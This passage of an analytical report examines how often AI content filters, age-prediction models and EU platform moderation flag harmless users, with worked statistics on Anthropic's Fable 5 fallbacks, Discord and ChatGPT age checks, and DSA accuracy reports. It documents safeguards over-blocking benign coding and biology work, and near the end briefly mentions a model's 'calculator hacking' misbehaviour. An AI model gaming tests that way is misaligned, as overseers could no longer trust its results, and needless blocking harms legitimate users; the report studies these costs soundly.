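Many of those flags belong to the safety margin, which grows when a developer lowers the classifier's threshold. Suppose 10 of 100,000 coding requests are harmful. A high threshold might catch 9 of them and flag 100 harmless requests. A lower one might catch all 10 but flag 2,000 harmless requests, which is 1,900 more harmless flags to stop one more harmful request. A developer might accept that trade-off if the harmful request could lead to an attack on a hospital, but not if it would only produce a nuisance.

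In a later post on the safeguards, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity work into four categories and described how the classifiers should treat each one:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, stealing data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
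| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, studying for a certificate | Allow, apart from mistakes in the safety margin |

The number of false positives depends on which of these categories count. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 flags, 300 are on benign work, 300 on low-risk work, 350 on penetration testers with permission from their clients and 50 on attackers. If only benign work counts, 30% of the flags are false positives. Adding low-risk work raises that to 60%, and adding the penetration testers raises it to 95%, the share of flags that fell on legitimate users.

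Outside testers examined only how well the safeguards stop misuse. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new versions and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Such tests don't show how the new classifier affected legitimate users, since a filter that blocked every request would also pass them. To measure that effect, the testers would have had to run both versions on the same ordinary coding requests and compare which requests each one flagged. Anthropic did not publish such a comparison.

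The closest outside evidence comes from BridgeMind, a benchmark project that tested Fable 5 again the day after its return. Rentier Digital, a technology blog, reports that 3 of BridgeMind's 12 TypeScript debugging tasks reached Fable 5 and the other 9 went to Opus 4.8. BridgeMind scored those 9 as zero, and Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9.

Nine out of 12 is a large share, but the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 95%, and the tasks were not a random sample of ordinary debugging. Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use, so most of these fallbacks were probably mistakes unless the tasks included security work.

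### August: fewer flags on biology

On 7 August Anthropic announced a reduction of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, and then retrained the classifier on new examples. Users would see far fewer fallbacks on questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Requests involving virology and other dual-use research would still go to a weaker model.

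Anthropic had checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests and research with dangerous uses, so nearly all of the flags it removed must have fallen on requests that Anthropic no longer considered worth blocking. If so, about 85% or more of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's own later standard. This estimate depends on testing that Anthropic did not describe in detail, but it is the closest thing to a published figure for the share of Fable 5's flags that fell on benign requests.

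The expected reduction in fallbacks of all kinds reportedly varied by product: 67% on Claude.ai, 55% on Cowork (Anthropic's tool for office tasks), 17% on Claude Code and 7% on the API. No first-hand confirmation of these figures was found, so the following calculation holds only if they are correct.

If biology accounted for a share b of a product's fallbacks and biology fallbacks fell by 85%, the product's total fallbacks fell by 0.85 × b. Dividing each product's total reduction by 0.85 therefore gives biology's earlier share, assuming the 85% applies to every product and nothing else changed.

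| Product | Reduction in all fallbacks | Biology's share before | Biology's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| API | 7% | 8% | 1% |

So biology would have caused almost four in five fallbacks on the chat product and one in five in the programming tool. The August change would have helped people with health questions a lot, while most programmers would barely have noticed it.

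The estimates for Claude.ai do not depend much on the 85%. Biology's earlier share would have been 71% if biology fallbacks there had fallen by 95%, and 89% if they had fallen by 75%. The share must have been at least 67%, because otherwise even removing every biology fallback would not have reduced the total as much as it fell. The API figure is less certain. API customers have to turn on fallbacks themselves, and without them a flagged request ends in a refusal, which Anthropic may have counted differently.

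In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement more narrowly, as an 85% drop in how often the biology safeguards trigger on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August announcement had applied the 85% to all biology-related fallbacks, which include professional research. If the September wording is accurate, the 79% on Claude.ai is only the share of fallbacks caused by elementary and medical questions, and biology's total share was higher.

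The difference matters most to researchers. If 700 of 1,000 biology fallbacks were on elementary questions and 300 were on research, an 85% reduction in the elementary ones would remove 595. The total would fall by about 60%, but the number on research would still be 300.

### September: one percentage for two quantities

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September with new cybersecurity safeguards. In its announcement, it wrote that the safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives and also told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session on average. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported the second claim and noted that it applied to some users.

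Interventions include correct flags as well as false positives. If 80 of 100 interventions were false positives, removing 60% of those would leave 32 false positives and 20 correct flags, so total interventions would fall by 48%. For the total to fall by 60%, correct flags would also have to fall from 20 to 8. Both claims can be true if nearly all the earlier interventions were false positives, or if the new safeguards also stopped flagging many requests that Anthropic had previously meant to block.

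Anthropic relaxed its rules to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, and gives this as part of the reason for the reduction. Penetration testing and writing exploits still trigger a fallback. Users benefit from the reduction, but it doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy, because some of it came from allowing more work rather than from recognizing harmless work more accurately.

The baseline for the September comparison is also unclear. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably means the July version. That version had increased the number of flags on harmless requests by an unknown amount, so part of the September improvement may only have reversed the July increase.

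The August figures allow a rough calculation for Claude Code. Of every 100 fallbacks in July, 20 concerned biology. If the other 80 all concerned cybersecurity, the August change would reduce the 20 to 3 and the September change would reduce the 80 to 32, leaving 35 of the original 100. How that total compares with the number at launch depends on how much the July classifier had increased cybersecurity fallbacks.

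| Increase in cybersecurity fallbacks in July | Fallbacks at launch | Fallbacks in September | Change since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | −65% |
| Doubled | 60 | 35 | −42% |
| Multiplied by 4 | 40 | 35 | −13% |
| Multiplied by 6 | 33 | 35 | +5% |

Fallbacks on Claude Code have therefore probably decreased since June, but how much depends mostly on the number Anthropic did not publish.

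### No measured rate by November

In Anthropic's publications through November 2026, we found no measurement of how often the filters triggered after launch. In an October version of the help page, Anthropic still warns people doing routine cybersecurity work to expect "high fallback rates" and describes biology, distillation and AI development as the categories with the lowest false positive rates, but it gives no figures for either claim. Anthropic charges customers for requests that the filters in these three categories block before the model has written anything, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does not charge for requests that the cybersecurity filter blocks at the same point.

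Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output across its index when it tested Fable 5.1 before release. This does not show that fallbacks had halved from the 8% reported in June, because the June figure counted tasks and the September one counted tokens. A fallback on a short exam question therefore weighs much less in the September figure than one on a long programming task. Fable 5's own score on the index had also changed, from 64.9 to 62, which suggests that the tests or the scoring had changed.

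The effect of a fallback on users also changed. At launch, all flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, but by August those about biology went to the newer Claude Opus 5. In September, Opus 5 scored 63 on the same index, one point above Fable 5. A patient asking about a lab result would probably lose little from this switch. Anthropic chose Opus 5 for these requests partly because it lacks Fable 5's abilities in biology, so a biologist might lose more.

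A measured rate would also need a breakdown by type of user, since the average falls when the people most affected leave. In the earlier example, biology made up 3% of sessions and the average fallback rate was 3.8%. If biologists stopped using Fable 5 and two thirds of the biology sessions disappeared, the average would drop to about 2% even if the filters hadn't improved. Users could realistically leave for this reason. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

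Anthropic had the data for a better estimate. From launch, it kept all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, and said one reason was to identify false positives. It could have drawn a random sample of flagged sessions, had reviewers judge which were harmless and published the result for each product. Since September, Anthropic has let eligible business customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without any data retention. It can still count flags on their traffic, but reviewers cannot go back and read the requests to judge whether they were harmless.

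## Age checks at Discord and ChatGPT

A platform that restricts what minors can do also affects legitimate users when it mistakes adults for minors or makes them prove their age. Discord, a chat service, forecast in February 2026 that over 90% of its users would never need to verify their age. OpenAI had begun estimating ChatGPT users' ages a month earlier.

### How software estimates an age

An age-prediction model estimates whether a user is an adult from the account's records instead of an identity document. The developer trains the model on accounts whose owners' ages are known, for example from ID checks, to find patterns that separate adults from minors. The model then applies those patterns to all other accounts.

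The games platform Roblox (2026) uses a different kind of model for each kind of signal. Decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones, handle counts and totals. A language model handles text, and small neural networks handle summaries of behaviour that Roblox also uses to predict what a user will want to do next.

Discord's *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* lists the inputs to its age model as the account's age, whether it has a payment method on file, the types of servers (Discord's chat communities) the user has joined and general activity patterns. Discord says the model does not use the content of messages. *Learning From Structure*, also from Discord, describes how the company represents users, servers and games as lists of numbers, a format that would let a model compare one account's communities with those of known adults.

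Some of these signals are much stronger than others. Discord's minimum age is 13 or higher, so an account opened more than five years ago belongs to an adult if its owner obeyed the rule. A month-old account in a few Minecraft servers could belong to a 15-year-old or to a teacher. Mistakes will therefore probably cluster among adults who are new to Discord or share teenagers' interests.

The model outputs a score, and the developer decides which scores count as adult. Discord classifies accounts as adult, teen or unconfirmed, and new accounts stay unconfirmed until Discord has enough information about them. According to Engadget's *Discord rolls out its revised age verification policy*, unconfirmed accounts get two of the three restrictions on teen accounts: they cannot see age-restricted content, and messages from strangers go to a separate inbox. An adult the model cannot classify therefore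 loses much the same access as one it misclassifies as a teenager.

### Discord's plan and the delay

On 9 February 2026, Discord (2026) announced that all accounts worldwide would get teen settings by default from early March. Only users confirmed as adults would be able to enter age-restricted servers, unblur sensitive images or change certain message settings. Users could confirm their age with a video selfie or an ID, and some would be able to skip this check because of a model running in the background.

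Many users concluded that everyone would have to scan their face or upload an ID. They also had reason not to trust Discord with their documents, because its customer service supplier had a data breach in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Discord offers clarification on age assurance as users search for alternatives* cites a 10,000% rise in US searches for "Discord alternatives" over 48 hours. That is about a hundredfold increase, but without the starting number it does not show how many people searched, let alone how many left.

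Discord replied that "the vast majority of people" would never have to confirm their age. On 24 February it put the share at over 90% and postponed the global launch to the second half of the year. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's co-founder and chief technology officer, wrote that the company had failed to explain the plan clearly.

The launch came in September. In a post dated the 22nd, Discord repeated that "more than 90% of you" would not be asked to confirm their age. By then it had added ways to confirm age without a selfie or an ID, including credit cards and the age ranges held by Apple's and Google's app stores.

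### What the 90% includes

Most of the people covered by this forecast may never put the age model to the test. Discord asks for proof only if someone wants age-restricted content or settings and the model has not already placed them in the adult group. If a share a of users wants such access, and the model fails to confirm a share u of those users as adults, then

share of users asked = a × u.

Discord says that most users do not access age-restricted content, which puts a, the share who do, below 50%. It gives no exact figure, and the forecast is much easier to meet if a is small.

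| Users who want restricted content or settings | Share of them Discord could ask for proof without exceeding 10% of all users |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |

In the last row, the forecast would hold even if Discord had no age model. Discord's forecast did not include u, the useful number for an adult who uses age-restricted servers.

Discord's descriptions of the 90% also differ. In a note added to its press release on 24 February, Discord attributes the figure to automatic age determination. In the longer post linked from that note, it attributes the figure only "in part" to the model, and also counts people who never seek restricted content.

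Discord's forecast became easier to satisfy between February and September. In February, Discord forecast that over 90% of users would continue to use it "exactly as they do today". In September, it forecast that more than 90% would not be asked to confirm their age. An adult who is wrongly placed in the teen group and never tries to change it counts as a success under the September wording but not the February one.

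Discord reported more than 200 million monthly users in February, so the remaining 10% could be as many as 20 million people. The February forecast also left out countries such as the UK, Australia and Brazil, where Discord says the law may not let it rely on its own model.

### Trading missed minors for restricted adults

As with content filters, a stricter threshold catches more minors but restricts more adults. For example, suppose that out of 1,000 users, 900 are adults and 100 are minors. All the numbers in this example are invented.

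| Threshold | Minors treated as adults | Adults restricted | Adults' share of all restricted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 12 | 27 (3%) | 23% |
| Strict | 5 | 72 (8%) | 43% |
| Very strict | 1 | about 210 (23%) | 68% |

Moving from the loose threshold to the strict one protects 7 more minors and restricts 45 more adults, or about 6 adults for each minor. The next step protects 4 more minors and restricts about 138 more adults, or roughly 35 for each minor. The last row is based on the assumption that adults' and minors' scores each follow a bell curve with the same spread. The first two rows fit such curves if their centres are about three standard deviations apart.

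A better model would let the developer restrict fewer adults without missing more minors. If the centres were four standard deviations apart, the developer could restrict about 8 adults instead of 72 while still missing 5 minors.

Overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between these thresholds. The loose threshold classifies 96.1% of users correctly and the strict one 92.3%, although the strict one protects more minors. Treating everyone as an adult would be 90% accurate but would protect no minors. Discord claims "an accuracy level matching what's possible with biometrics", but users cannot tell from this how many adults Discord restricts or how many minors it misses.

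An unconfirmed group makes the error rate look even lower. Suppose a platform puts users in the adult group only if they pass the strict threshold, and in the teen group only if they fail the loose one. The 45 adults and 7 minors in between become unconfirmed. Only 27 adults and 5 minors are in the wrong group, which is 3.2% of users, but 72 adults still face restrictions because the 45 unconfirmed adults are restricted too.

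Discord says on a help page that "a small percent of accounts will land in the wrong group." It doesn't give the percentage or separate adults from minors. If the 3.2% from the example applied to 200 million users, 6.4 million would be in the wrong group, not counting the adults among unconfirmed users. GamesRadar+'s *After co-founder apology, Discord rolls out "rightfully" controversial age verification system anyway* quotes a similar admission, "No model is perfect".

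### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its model uses signals such as the age of the account, the times of day the user is active and the user's stated age. If the user's age is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its under-18 settings, which limit content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. It has no separate group for unconfirmed users, so adults whose age the model cannot determine get the same settings as teenagers.

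These settings change ChatGPT's answers, whereas much of Discord works as before for adults who never enter an age-restricted server. Adults can restore full access to ChatGPT by verifying their age with a selfie or an ID through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Discord tested Persona in the UK in January but decided against it because its facial age estimation did not run entirely on the user's device. Adults who share that concern may prefer to keep the restricted version of ChatGPT.

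The only public error rate comes from a 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often the system classifies adults as minors, or how many adults have had to verify their age.

The 12% alone is of little use for estimating how many adults are wrongly restricted. With the same bell curves as before, a system that misses 12% of minors would wrongly restrict about 20% of adults if the centres were two standard deviations apart, 3% at three and 0.2% at four. OpenAI could also reduce the 12% without improving the model, by moving the threshold and restricting more adults. A report of fewer missed minors would therefore be hard to interpret without the share of adults wrongly restricted at the same threshold.

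### What Discord promised to publish

Discord made more specific promises about disclosure than most developers in the earlier cases. Biometric Update's *Discord launches age-adaptive design, says 90% of users won’t need active checks* reports that the vendor list and the technical post were available at the September launch. Discord has only begun to provide the counts it promised for its transparency reports.

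| Promised in February | Status after the September launch |
|---|---|
| List of verification vendors and how they handle data | Published |
| Technical explanation of the age model | Published |
| Number of users asked to verify | Announced in the 2026 report, for three countries |
| Methods they used | Announced in the 2026 report, for three countries |
| How often the model settled a user's age without any action from them | Not among the counts announced in the 2026 report |

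Discord's transparency report (2026) covers March 2025 to March 2026, so it can't be used to test a forecast about a launch in September. Its age-check data are for the UK, Australia and Brazil, and Discord describes some of them as "directional". Brazil's law took effect on 17 March 2026, so the data include only about two weeks of mandatory checks there.

The British count could still help assess the forecast. In the UK, Discord does not use the model to assign age groups, so anyone who wants age-restricted content has to confirm their age. The share of British users asked to do so therefore estimates a, the share who want such access. If that share were 15%, and people elsewhere behaved similarly, Discord's forecast would hold as long as the model confirmed at least a third of those users as adults. The estimate would be too low if many British users avoided restricted content because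 of the checks.

Any future global count will also need a denominator. Discord reports more than 200 million monthly users and more than 90 million daily users. If it asked 15 million people to verify, that would be 7.5% of monthly users and nearly 17% of daily users, so the forecast would be right only if measured against monthly users.

Even if Discord keeps every promise, outsiders will not learn how often it puts adults in the wrong group. The promised counts cover how many users were asked for an age check and how they responded, and the technical post was meant to explain the signals and privacy limits. Biometric Update praised Discord for giving far more detail than Meta or YouTube, but explaining how a model works does not show how often it makes mistakes.

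### Checking an age against the truth

An age model's errors are much easier to measure than a content filter's, because whether a person is at least 18 is a matter of fact, while reviewers can disagree about whether a virology question is harmless. A developer could draw a random sample of accounts, pay their owners to prove their age and compare the results with the model's predictions.

The sample could also be fairly small because the errors are more common. Measuring the error rate with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 3,200 adults if the rate is 3%, and about 730 minors if the rate is 12%. The same precision would take about 200,000 conversations for a filter that flags 0.05% of them.

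In the UK, Discord may already have much of the data for such a test. It could run the model in shadow mode on accounts whose owners have confirmed their age, if the law and Discord's privacy promises allow it. The result would not apply to all adults, because people who choose to confirm their age probably differ from those who don't.

Outsiders could run their own test, since Discord users know how old they are and can see their age group in their settings. If researchers surveyed 1,000 randomly chosen adult users and 30 were in the teen group, the true rate would probably be between about 2% and 4%. The same survey could count unconfirmed adults. It would have been less reliable in the first days after the launch, because Discord acknowledged that a bug made some accounts appear unconfirmed on older versions of the app.

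Proof of age can be wrong too. A face scan gives only an estimate, which is least useful for people close to 18. A teenager might use a parent's credit card. User corrections mostly reveal adults who were wrongly placed in the teen group, since a 16-year-old placed in the adult group has no reason to complain.

Adults who never ask for a correction are harder to count. The digital rights group EFF argues that no current method of checking age protects privacy, works for everyone and is consistently accurate across all groups. Some adults have no suitable document or will not hand one over. Discord acknowledged that identity checks are a matter of safety for some communities.

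Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a platform wrongly restricts 100,000 adults. Of these, 30,000 prove their age, 60,000 accept the restrictions and 10,000 leave. If the platform counts only successful corrections, it will find 30% of its mistakes. A later survey of its users would find the 60,000 who are still restricted but miss the 10,000 who left. The number of wrongly restricted adults would then appear to have fallen by 40%, even if the model had not improved.

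To include the people who left, the platform would have to record each account's age group at launch and follow those accounts for several months. It could compare how often restricted adults left with how often similar, unrestricted adults did. It would still have to estimate how many of the people who left without proving their age were adults.

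## Error rates published under the EU's Digital Services Act

Discord decided what to disclose about its age checks, and the AI developers did the same with their filters. By contrast, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms in the European Union to publish figures at least once a year on the accuracy of their automated moderation. The law was written for decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account, but it is a useful test of what outsiders learn when companies have to report their errors.

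### What platforms must report

Article 15(1)(e), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires companies to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error of the automated means" they use for moderation. They must also describe these systems, their exact purposes and any safeguards. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

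Article 42 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months and to give separate accuracy figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out common templates that companies have had to use since July 2025. The templates include the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation. As these terms are usually defined, accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave content alone. Precision is the share of removals that were right, or 100% minus the benign share of flags. Recall is the share of rule-breaking content that the system removed.

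Companies must give separate figures for each type of moderation system and explain their choice of indicators. But the instructions for these fields don't specify formulas, a minimum sample size or a margin of error.

For the largest platforms, the first reporting period under the new rules ran from July to December 2025, and reports were due within two months of its end. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2 March 2026) confirms that the deadline passed the week before.

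### The first figures in the common format

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the files of eight large platforms. The first three columns of figures below come from their study. The last two are calculated from those three, assuming each platform used the usual definitions and measured everything on one sample.

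| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of sample that broke the rules | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less | under 0.03% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% | under 0.05% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% | about 0.1% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% | about 11% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible | impossible |
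| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% | over 40% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% | about 0.6% |
| YouTube (without ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% | about 0.0003% |

To get the implied figures, suppose a share h of the sample broke the rules, and write A for accuracy, P for precision and R for recall. The system correctly removes a share hR of the sample, and for each correct removal it makes (1 − P)/P wrong ones. It also misses a share h(1 − R). These two kinds of mistake add up to 1 − A, so

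h = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P].

Dividing the wrong removals by the harmless share of the sample, 1 − h, gives the false positive rate.

The platforms seem to have measured very different things. About 1% of the content in the Facebook and YouTube samples breaks the rules, so those samples could be ordinary content. In the Pinterest and X samples, three quarters of the content breaks the rules, so they look more like collections of posts that somebody already suspected. The platforms' ranking also depends on the measure used. YouTube has the highest share of wrong removals, nearly 14%, but the lowest implied false positive rate.

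As with age checks, overall accuracy is a poor guide here. YouTube's accuracy was 98.9%, but its recall was 0.15%, which means its automated systems removed only about one in 670 items that broke the rules. YouTube's figures are less certain than the others in the table because it filed ranges instead of averages for some of this data.

Snapchat reported precision of 94%, recall of 95% and accuracy of 84%. These figures cannot all describe one sample, because with that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 89%. Snapchat may have averaged over several systems, used different samples or defined accuracy in its own way.

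TikTok's recall figure may measure only how much of its enforcement was automated. The figure is 93.8%, and Social Media Today reports the same percentage as the share of all violating content that TikTok's automated systems acted on without human review. If "violating content" here means content that TikTok found, the figure leaves out everything TikTok missed, which recall should account for.

The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered 7. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves on whether LinkedIn reported by language or by country. Snapchat said it generally does not track the language of content. Without error rates for each language, readers cannot tell whether a system with a low average error rate makes frequent mistakes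 in Maltese or Estonian.

### What Meta and TikTok count as an error

TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions, the figure it reported as precision, had been "confirmed as correct". In that statement, TikTok did not say who confirmed them or how many decisions they checked.

Even a small error rate produces many mistakes at TikTok's size. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026) reports 112 million removals in the EU in the second half of 2025. If automated systems made 93.8% of those removals and 2.4% of the automated removals were wrong, they wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months.

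TikTok's totals are hard to compare over time. TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals for the previous half-year, but the later figure included comments for the first time. For the first half of 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) gives about 104 million removals, 94.1% of them automated.

Meta publishes a second estimate outside the DSA templates. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines enforcement precision as the percentage of removals that were correct, and puts it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. Neither post describes the sample or says who judged whether the removals were correct.

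These percentages are lower than the 96% and 97% in Meta's DSA files. Both sets could be right, because the DSA figures cover automated decisions in the EU, while Meta's own measure is global and includes decisions by human reviewers. Depending on the source, a reader could therefore find that about 4% or about 10% of Facebook's removals are mistakes.

Meta also reports the same mistakes as a share of all content produced, which comes to less than one in 1,000 pieces. This rate looks a hundred times better than one in ten removals only because the denominator includes everything people post, and Meta removes less than 1% of that.

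A six-month average can hide a short rise in errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. If the daily number had exactly doubled for three days, the total for the half-year would have risen by only about 1.6%.

Error rates can also differ by type of content, which an overall average doesn't show. In the first half of 2025, spam accounted for 10.9 million of Facebook's 19.3 million automated removals of non-advertising content in the EU, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). If the mix stayed the same and 99% of the spam removals were correct, an overall precision of 96% would mean that only about 92% of the other removals were correct, an error rate about twice the published average. Separate figures for each classifier could reveal such a difference.

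### Reversed appeals

When the error rate hasn't been measured directly, people often estimate it from the share of appealed decisions that a platform reverses. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 2,000 users appeal and the platform restores 600 posts. It could report that it reversed 0.6% of removals or 30% of appeals. Neither is the true error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those whose posts were removed.

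Assume that the platform decides every appeal correctly, so 600 appeals came from users whose posts it had wrongly removed and 1,400 from users whose posts had broken the rules. The same counts are compatible with very different error rates:

| Posts wrongly removed | True error rate | Wrongly removed posts appealed | Correctly removed posts appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 60% | 1.4% |
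| 5,000 | 5% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 30,000 | 30% | 2% | 2% |

The reversal rate of 30% equals the error rate only in the last row, where wronged users are no more likely to appeal than anyone else. If they are more likely to appeal, the true error rate is below 30%. It is at least 0.6%, and equals 0.6% only if every wronged user appeals. A review of 1,000 randomly chosen removals would narrow the range to about 3.6% to 6.4% if 5% of them were wrong.

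Published reversal rates depend on who complained. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms overturned about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally in the DSA's first two years. Maynard (2026), in *DSA appeals*, found a rate of about 40% for the second half of 2025, but warned that services define complaints differently. Appeals Centre Europe (2026), an independent body that users can turn to, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the disputes where it could review the content. These rates cover only contested decisions, so they do not show that platforms get a third or more of all their decisions wrong.

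Some reversals correct missed violations rather than wrongful removals. The DSA template also counts complaints from people who reported a post and objected when the platform left it up. If the platform then removes the post, that counts as a reversal.

Platforms can also influence who appeals. Maynard counted about 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same half-year, 1.52 million of them at YouTube. Users who fear a suspension may not contest a wrongful removal, and the platform would then record fewer of its mistakes.

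Reversals are still useful as a warning that errors may be rising. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests Meta was blocking more harmless posts, but doesn't show how many more. In 2019, a group of experts commissioned by Facebook recommended that it publish reversal rates, but not as "the sole public metric of accuracy".

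### Checking the reports against the public database

The DSA also requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision, with the reasons for it, to a public database. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million records for the second half of 2025. The records describe the decision but do not include the content or a link to it, so outsiders cannot judge whether a removal was correct. They can still compare the number of decisions in the database with the number in the platform's own report.

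For decisions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, the two counts should match. Often they don't:

| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184 million | 172 million |
| TikTok | 169 million | 259 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 million | 30 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

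These gaps make it impossible to calculate an error rate from the database. If YouTube had made 100,000 mistakes, they would be 0.3% of the decisions in its report but 59% of the decisions in the database.

The records can also be wrong about automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual and dated them to the day the content was posted, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but classified no records as fully automated. TikTok submitted no records on 36 days, and X took a median of 31 days to submit a record.

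Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and an automatic check of each file before publication. They could find these contradictions only because the law made platforms file two sets of figures in comparable formats. Nobody could run a similar check on Anthropic's 5% of sessions or OpenAI's "very small portion of traffic".

Article 37 also requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits. In a law article, Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the DSA's most significant innovations for dealing with disclosures that nobody can verify. But according to Davy, the first audit reports on how platforms manage risk do not yet really address how to measure whether moderation works.

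### Forecasts, people and chatbots

The reporting duties cover only past periods. A large platform that switches on a new filter on 1 July does not have to forecast the filter's errors, and its report on that half-year is not due until the end of the following February. If the platform changed other systems at the same time, a change in its average error rate would not show the new filter's effect.

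The templates also do not require platforms to report how many people were affected. Platforms report the number of removals, suspensions and complaints, and separately their monthly users, so outsiders cannot tell how many people were affected by the roughly 2.5 million wrong removals estimated for TikTok.

The DSA already applies to some AI chat services. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet, 2026), a Danish report on transparency, cites a Commission investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X. A standalone service such as ChatGPT would have to publish accuracy figures only if it, or part of it, counts as an "intermediary service". That category more clearly covers a site that hosts its users' posts than a chatbot that writes its own answers.

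The templates would suit chatbots poorly, even those that fall under the law. They have fields for removing, demoting or labelling content and for suspending accounts, but none for refusing to answer a question or sending it to a weaker model. A chatbot company could report how many accounts it suspended without disclosing how many harmless requests its filters blocked.

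## Why forecasts may come out too low

For six of these measures, the developer gave an advance figure, or at least a phrase, that outsiders can compare with the outcome. OpenAI does not appear to have published a forecast for ChatGPT's age checks, and the Digital Services Act does not require one, so the table leaves both out. Anthropic set the 0.1% for the Constitutional Classifiers as a refusal rate on a public test set and did not announce it to users as a prediction.

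| Measure | Forecast | Unit | Data behind it | What became known later | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's photo scanning | Less than one in a trillion per year | Accounts | A test on 100 million photos and an assumed worst case | Apple never launched it. Portraits collided far more often than other pictures | The arithmetic, but not the test |
| Constitutional Classifiers | 0.1% | Requests | WildChat's public conversations | 0.073% and 0.038% on production traffic | No |
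| Codex rerouting | "A very small portion" | Traffic, undefined | Not published | Users reported mistakes, but OpenAI published no rate | No |
| Fable 5's hidden limit | About 0.03%, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations | Traffic and organizations | Not published | Anthropic replaced the limit within days | No |
| Fable 5's visible filters | Less than 5% | Sessions | "Early data" from an undescribed sample | Anthropic tightened the filters once and loosened them twice, but published no later rate | Only on test questions |
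| Discord's age checks | Less than 10% asked for proof | Users | Not published | No worldwide count yet | Not yet |

None of the six cases shows that a forecast was too low. Only the Constitutional Classifiers case has a measured rate, and the figure from its test set was too high.

In four cases, an underestimate has been alleged but not shown. Codex users complained of mistaken rerouting, and people on Twitter claimed that Fable 5's hidden limit affected far more than 0.03% of traffic. Bug reports and benchmark results raised doubts about the 5% figure for the visible filters. None of these critics had a random sample of ordinary use. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel expected Apple's system to flag a substantial number of innocent users, but their collision rates don't establish that it would. Discord's forecast can't be checked until the company publishes a worldwide count.

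Similar forecasts can miss by a wide margin. OpenAI's prediction for "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of about 21, though it concerned the model's own misbehaviour rather than a filter. There are almost no results to compare with forecasts for filters, so the argument that these forecasts tend to be too low is based on how developers produce them.

### Test sets compared with real use

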